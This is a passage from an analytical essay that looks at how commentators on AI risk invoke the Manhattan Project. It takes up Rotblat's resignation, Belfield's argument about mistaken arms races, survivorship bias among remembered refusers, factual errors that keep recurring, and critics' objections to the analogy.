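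The author also lists features of Los Alamos that might have weakened people's scruples, such as secrecy, admiration for the leaders, a shared enemy, the youth of the staff and the habit of playfully calling a bomb a "gadget". Avoiding every workplace like that would be impractical, so the author suggests that people who notice these features talk to outsiders. One reader replied that they somewhat regretted drifting into the AI world without seeking out enough people who doubted the case for AI risk.

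This advice fits the complicated Rotblat in the archives better than the hero of the usual story. If he had left purely because he was braver than other people, others could learn little from his example. The distinction between red lines and red flags is also useful for AI, where a researcher may never get a single piece of news as decisive as what Chadwick told Rotblat. But the advice generalises from one man, and Robert Wilson, who also listened to Bohr, stayed. There is also no sign that Rotblat wrote his condition down, and he kept working for months while he doubted that his reason still held, so his case is better evidence that people need such a rule than that the rule works.

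### The races that were not races

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) makes the most careful use of the bomb project in this literature. It describes two occasions when able and well-meaning people wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy to a decisive weapon, and is not mainly about Rotblat.

Szilard and his colleagues feared a German bomb, but by Belfield's account Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield thinks the Allied effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. If they had arrived in the mid-1950s, Stalin would have been dead, and international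 control might have had a better chance.

The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, read secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. He worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack, and he did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty for the United States.

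Belfield tells AI researchers to check whether they are really in a race, to be wary when someone insists on secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily. He worried in particular that fear of a Chinese project would lead the United States into a national sprint to build artificial general intelligence. A version in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) adds that the earlier sprint to build missiles brought them into service sooner, and that they leave a president only minutes to react to an apparent attack.

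This is a stronger use of the history than most appeals to Rotblat because it doesn't depend on knowing what he was thinking. It has limits, some of which Belfield points out. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb. In the discussion below the essay, he also accepted that two vivid stories do not establish a pattern, and he thought the physicists had arguably been right to start, given what they knew. By 2026 AI companies were competing in public, so his first lesson applies less to them than to claims about what a foreign government is doing in secret.

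### Why these scientists

The best-supported explanation for the citations is that governments keep bringing up the Manhattan Project. Cooper was writing as the incoming Trump administration promoted "Manhattan Projects" for AI, and Common Dreams was responding to the US Department of Energy's call for a new one. When an official holds up the project as a model, critics can reply that one of its scientists walked out. Researchers on AI policy also study the bomb's development for lessons unrelated to refusal. Ord (2022), for instance, examines what a nation needed to build a bomb, how well secrecy and spying worked, and whether scientists could give useful estimates of the bomb's cost and effects. Anyone who reads much of this history is likely to come across Rotblat.

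The 2023 film *Oppenheimer* gave people an occasion to make the comparison. Nielsen delivered *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023) before a private screening for an audience that included many people working on AI. He described meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and explained that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen, who had done unrelated research at Los Alamos in the 1990s, wanted his listeners to understand the scientists' choices from the inside before judging them. He recommended Rotblat's memoir, which he called superb, but said he was not yet confident which choices to endorse.

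Rotblat is not in the film, so it cannot explain why anyone chose him. Mitchell (2023), in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, quotes the critic Lauren Carroll Harris, who suspects that he was "too steady and untragic, incorruptible and unmemeable" for a blockbuster. His absence may even have encouraged writers to mention him, since it gave them something to point out, but Belfield had already mentioned him the year before the film came out.

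Rotblat's story suits an opinion column better than a film because a writer can tell it in two sentences. It has one man, one piece of news and one decision, and he left a short memoir to quote from. The Chicago scientists who wrote the Franck report and signed Szilard's petition are harder to summarise because they argued with one another, changed their text and stayed in their jobs. An article reposted by Portside presents them as its model of responsible science, and raises the question of whether machines should be allowed to decide on a nuclear strike, but it takes more space to explain what they did.

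Rotblat's Nobel Prize probably also helps explain why writers cite him. Mitchell, who was editing the leading antinuclear magazine *Nuclear Times* when Rotblat's essay came out in 1985, had never heard of him. If even Mitchell didn't know the name, few AI researchers would know it now without the essay and the prize ten years later. Physics World's *Joseph Rotblat dies* mentions both the resignation and the prize in its opening paragraph. Cooper's argument is about whom the Nobel committees honour, so it would hardly work with a dissenter who had not won a Nobel.

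Many people cite Wiener for a different reason, which is his predictions. The newsletter Pessimists Archive presents him as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and describes a 1959 speech that he opened with Samuel Butler's prediction, from the 1860s, that machines would evolve past people and rule them. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, writing in Technology and Society, quote his later warning that without perfect programming and tireless human oversight the new technology would be "a two-edged sword". Readers who come to Wiener for these warnings then find that he had also refused a missile engineer's request, which makes him more attractive as an authority. The refusal is a reason to respect his principles, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

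### The refusers nobody remembers

Rotblat's fame makes refusal look more effective than it probably is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 scientists refuse weapons work and five later become influential. Historians remember four of those five and only one of the other 95. A reader who looks up the five remembered refusers will find that four, or 80 per cent, were influential, when only 5 per cent of all the refusers were.

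Ellsberg believed that his father, who designed factories, was the only person to leave the hydrogen bomb programme because he objected to the weapon. His father kept quiet about it, and we know of him because his son became famous for something else. Others may have left for the same reason without it becoming publicly known.

The same filter applies to those who stayed. Oppenheimer's regrets are famous, but thousands of people worked on the bomb, and most left no public record of what they felt. Writers who compare Rotblat with Oppenheimer are comparing two very unusual men. The filter can also hide successes. A scientist who thinks of a weapon and never tells anyone leaves no project for historians to study, though that refusal may achieve more than Rotblat's did.

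### Mistakes that recur

The most damaging mistake about Rotblat appears in a reader's reply to Belfield's essay, which claims that he acted on information every scientist at Los Alamos had. Rotblat heard the decisive news from Chadwick, who had access to intelligence. If his colleagues had known the same facts in 1944, their staying would look like a failure of conscience. Most of them probably didn't, so they stayed partly because they lacked information, a problem that calls for openness more than courage. Lack of information is a much weaker explanation for staying after May 1945, when everyone knew that Germany was beaten.

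Writers also confuse the date when Germany gave up its bomb effort with the date when the Allies found out. Cooper says the German effort stopped in 1944, about two years after it actually did. The earlier date is needed to judge whether the race was real, and the later one to judge when a physicist should have quit. A reader given only the 1944 date would miss Belfield's point that the Allies had no serious competitor for most of the project.

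Posner makes a similar mistake about the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. He says its purpose was to win the Second World War, shorten the fighting and save lives, but Einstein signed it a month before the war began. Szilard was afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first. The difference matters for AI because "a rival may get it" and "we could win with it" are separate arguments, and only the first fails if there turns out to be no rival.

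Some accounts also oversimplify Szilard's petition. According to Common Dreams, it urged Truman not to use the bomb on Japan. The final version asked only for conditions on the bomb's use, because Szilard had weakened the text to get more signatures.

Wiener's refusal was limited, but his admirers tend to describe it as total. Technology and Society says he staunchly refused to contribute to any research that he believed might inadvertently make destructive technology possible. Yet he let a publisher sell his wartime report in 1949, and had already concluded that holding such ideas back would not work. The error matters because it leads AI researchers to cite him in support of withholding results, a practice he had largely given up on.

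Other mistakes do less harm. The Physics World obituary calls Rotblat the only physicist to resign from the Manhattan Project, which makes dissent look rarer than it was. The claim is too broad, since many left for other reasons once the war was over. A blog post about Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic wrongly says that several scientists walked out during the project, making resignation look normal. Neither error affects whether Rotblat was right. Cooper's essay says Rotblat took up medical physics after the war but omits that the change took about five years, which matters only to someone who wants to copy his career.

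### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think nobody should compare AI with the bomb at all. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, complains that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us all. He thinks the companies know that investment depends on such attention. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, wonders whether well-funded people who tell apocalyptic stories about AI want to re-create something like the military-industrial complex and its job security. On this view, the comparison with Los Alamos is a kind of boast, meant to persuade governments that AI researchers are as important as the physicists of 1945 and deserve similar budgets.

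The theory has some merit. The Energy Department used the comparison as a slogan, and even a resignation can advertise the power of what the person was building. But the theory fits companies better than it fits the people who leave them. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares by leaving, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested ones at Anthropic. Coxon also spoke when AI was already prominent in the news. A warning that helps someone raise money may still be true. Matias concedes that he and other independent scientists are also making a financial argument when they call for outside evaluation of AI.

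His deeper complaint is that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from systems already in wide use. Scientists who refused weapons work can be quoted in support of this complaint. In 2017, Technology and Society used Wiener's 1947 letter to criticise Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, which had formed a partnership to deal with the ethics of AI among themselves. It argued that Wiener would not have trusted companies to regulate themselves in private, and one can accept that argument without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

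Others find the comparison too vague to be useful. A PC Gamer headline about nuclear experts and AI includes the remark "I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project for AI". The phrase can mean secrecy, military control, haste or a lot of money. Belfield specifies the scale of spending. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year, and he calculated that an AI equivalent in 2022 would cost roughly $84 billion a year. Many writers don't say which feature of the project they mean, though doing so could answer this objection.

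The laureates who met at the Vatican asked for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in systems that command and launch nuclear weapons, where a fault in the AI could set off the weapons. Clarke reports that the organisers also made a comparison, calling the AI race "equally dangerous" to the nuclear one. Only this comparison is open to Pitcher's and Matias's objections.

AI can also be compared to nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A power station is both useful and dangerous, which is closer to how most people see AI. But engineers at a nuclear plant are expected to follow strict rules and shut the reactor down when something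 goes wrong, not to resign on principle. Robinson's comparison therefore supports regulating the labs but gives their staff no particular reason to leave.
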